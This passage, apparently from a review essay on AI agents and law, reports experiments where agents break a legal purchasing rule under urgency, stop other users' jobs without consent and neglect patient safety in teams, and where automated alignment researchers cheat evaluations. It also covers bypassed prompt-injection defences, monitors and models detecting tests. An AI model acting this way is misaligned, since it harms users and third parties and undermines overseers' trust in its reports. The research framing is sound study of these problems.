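An audit was unlikely, and the fine only equalled the extra cost of obeying, so breaking the rule was cheaper on average. People, too, sometimes treat a small fine as a price. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported in 2000 that when Israeli day-care centres began fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late.

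Both camps can use this finding. For lawmakers, it is another reason to avoid small, rarely enforced penalties. Engineers can point to GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash, which obeyed the stated requirement at least 90 per cent of the time whatever the fine. Their developers had evidently made them obey more consistently, but Okamoto and colleagues could not predict such consistency from developers' accounts of their training or from standard safety tests.

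Pressure from inside the company reduced compliance more. A manager's general permission to choose any supplier reduced it to zero in 15 of the 48 combinations of model and fine. An urgent deadline reduced it to 9 per cent or less in every model. The prompt in these tests described the state's regulation only as "covering" such purchases, so some of the models may not have interpreted it as a strict requirement. Each combination had at most 25 trials, which makes the individual percentages imprecise.

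Nobody collected a fine, and the company, not the model, would have paid it. The experiment therefore shows how a description of enforcement changes the way a model treats a rule, but it can't show whether a model would learn from being penalised. According to Hyland-Wood and colleagues, *Law in Silico* similarly found that simulated people committed fewer crimes when they expected harsher punishment.

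Other tests suggest that ordinary business instructions weaken caution. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) reports 3,600 trials on eight models. An instruction to maximise profit shifted the models' judgement of ambiguous safety warnings by 6.8 percentage points, even though it also warned against failing to report serious risks. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) found that agents tended to prioritise finishing a task over complying with American copyright law.

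### Safe agents in unsafe teams

A model that behaves well alone may behave worse in a group. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 a patient on average. No program could do both, because catching 95 per cent of cases in the test group would have cost at least $1,445 a patient, so the models had to decide how far to put safety ahead of cost.

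Some runs used a single agent and others a manager with eight programmers, all running on the same model. The share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams of Claude Mythos Preview than for programs written by one copy working alone. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and only about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models tested. A regulator who tested one copy of a model would therefore have learned little about how nine copies would behave together.

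In the sepsis task, the main cause seems to have been that no agent took responsibility for the whole program, much as bystanders in an emergency each leave it to someone else to help. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients, and try to fix it. These three differences statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap, but they explained the gap in the news task less well.

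Srinivasan and colleagues tried several ways of organising the teams. Group chats and reviews of one another's work did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any agent's code, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before work began. A law could require a measure like this. Since 2016, for example, British banks have had to name senior managers who answer for particular areas. But the remedy relied on an agent that already tended to protect patients once it was clearly responsible for doing so, and it would not help if the safety lead had bad aims.

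All of those agents worked for the same client. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) instead gave each user a separate agent and made the agents share something scarce, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. They compared these teams with a single agent acting for everybody, across 77 scenarios and up to five models. The teams did worse in all four settings. With a shared computing budget, a single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result, while teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 30 per cent when they could talk to each other and 7 per cent when they could not.

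The best remedy depended on the setting. In one, agents often placed shared food orders and bookings before reading messages from the other users' agents. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts with a software check that blocked the order until the agent had read them. Opus 5 honoured the user's request in 73 per cent of the reruns, compared with 46 per cent without the check. At the clinic, clearer instructions were enough. They raised Opus 5's success rate from 71 to 95 per cent, which was higher than the single agent's.

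Behaviour also varied by model. When sharing the computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between four and seven times per run on average, while Opus 5 never did. Another Claude model judged whether there had been consent, and nobody checked its judgements against human ones. The experiments measured how well the group did, not whether anybody broke a law, so they are better evidence about the design of shared systems than about legal deterrence.

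### How far training can be trusted

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had teams of AI agents look for ways to retrain small models to correct ten measurable faults, including deceiving users, flattering them and leaking private information. The agents proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, checked its test scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

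For all ten faults, the best method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. Most of the improvements carried over to larger models. The agents' methods also beat the ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven faults the researchers had worked on. The comparison was uneven because each human idea got one attempt, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150.

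The models improved but remained far from perfect. In two sets of runs on flattery, the agents closed only 23 and 29 per cent of the gap to a perfect score. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements would last through further training on other tasks. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 using only about 2,400 examples. The retrained model scored 65 per cent on an audit of all ten faults, close to the 72 per cent that the released Opus 4.8 reached after Anthropic's full training.

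The AI researchers also cheated. Chen and colleagues caught it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often when an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. A few agents tried to mislead the program that reviewed their proposals. Such cheating is fairly easy to catch when a test decides what counts as success. But *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that when research is hard for people to judge, AI researchers might produce convincing work containing mistakes that neither they nor humans notice. People would then trust a badly aligned system because they believed the research had succeeded.

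But training can evidently make a specific dangerous behaviour much rarer. A survey by Hyland-Wood and colleagues describes replays of an incident, found by the UK AI Security Institute, in which copies of one model had interfered with public code repositories. That model began the attack in 83 per cent of replays, while newer Claude models did so in 0 to 13 per cent. Defences against deliberate attackers have done worse. The survey also cites a test of twelve recent defences against attempts, by users or through documents, to make a model ignore its rules. Attackers got past most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time, although the designers had reported almost no successful attacks.

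Engineers can also try to catch bad behaviour that remains after training. Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in December 2026 that tools for translating a model's internal activity into text were becoming practical, and that the company already used monitors based on them. But the team did not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

### What a fine takes from an agent

Sanctions worked on the simulated firms and failed on Anchor, which suggests that a penalty steers an agent only if the agent acts as if it values what the penalty takes away. The A-corp proposal relies on the same condition, since it depends on AI managers protecting their company's money. None of these experiments tested whether agents in ordinary use meet that condition without being prompted to pursue profit.

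At present, an agent's owner largely decides what it pursues. A company that doesn't fear a large fine can tell its purchasing agent that the board wants lower costs, but one that does can order the agent to use certified suppliers at any price, or have software block the others. Fining the owner may therefore work even where fining the agent would be pointless. This is the most persuasive law-first reading of the experiments, and it favours ordinary corporate liability over penalties aimed at AI systems.

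It assumes, however, that the agent will follow its owner's orders. Okamoto and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the purchasing assistant to follow all laws whatever the user asked. When the fine was small, the rule used its vaguer wording and the user pleaded an urgent deadline, eleven of the twelve models complied with the rule 45 per cent of the time or less, while Qwen 3.5 always complied. A careful owner can't rely on an instruction that the model ignores when a user is in a hurry, and getting models to follow such instructions reliably is a technical problem.

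Very capable agents might meet the condition and still cause harm, because an agent that cares only about avoiding penalties has a reason to look for loopholes. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) considers an AI system that knows all the world's laws and has the goal of "maximum profit legally". It predicts that sanctions would fail because some of the system's tricks might be too complicated for people to notice. An agent that treated obeying the law as a duty would be safer, but engineers don't yet know how to train one reliably.

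A better comparison would use two copies of a model, one trained to obey competition law and one without that training, and run both in the simulated market with and without fines. It would also need rounds in which the models had good evidence that nobody was watching. Those rounds would be hard to arrange because, as Kolt and colleagues note, some AI systems can already detect when they are in a safety test.
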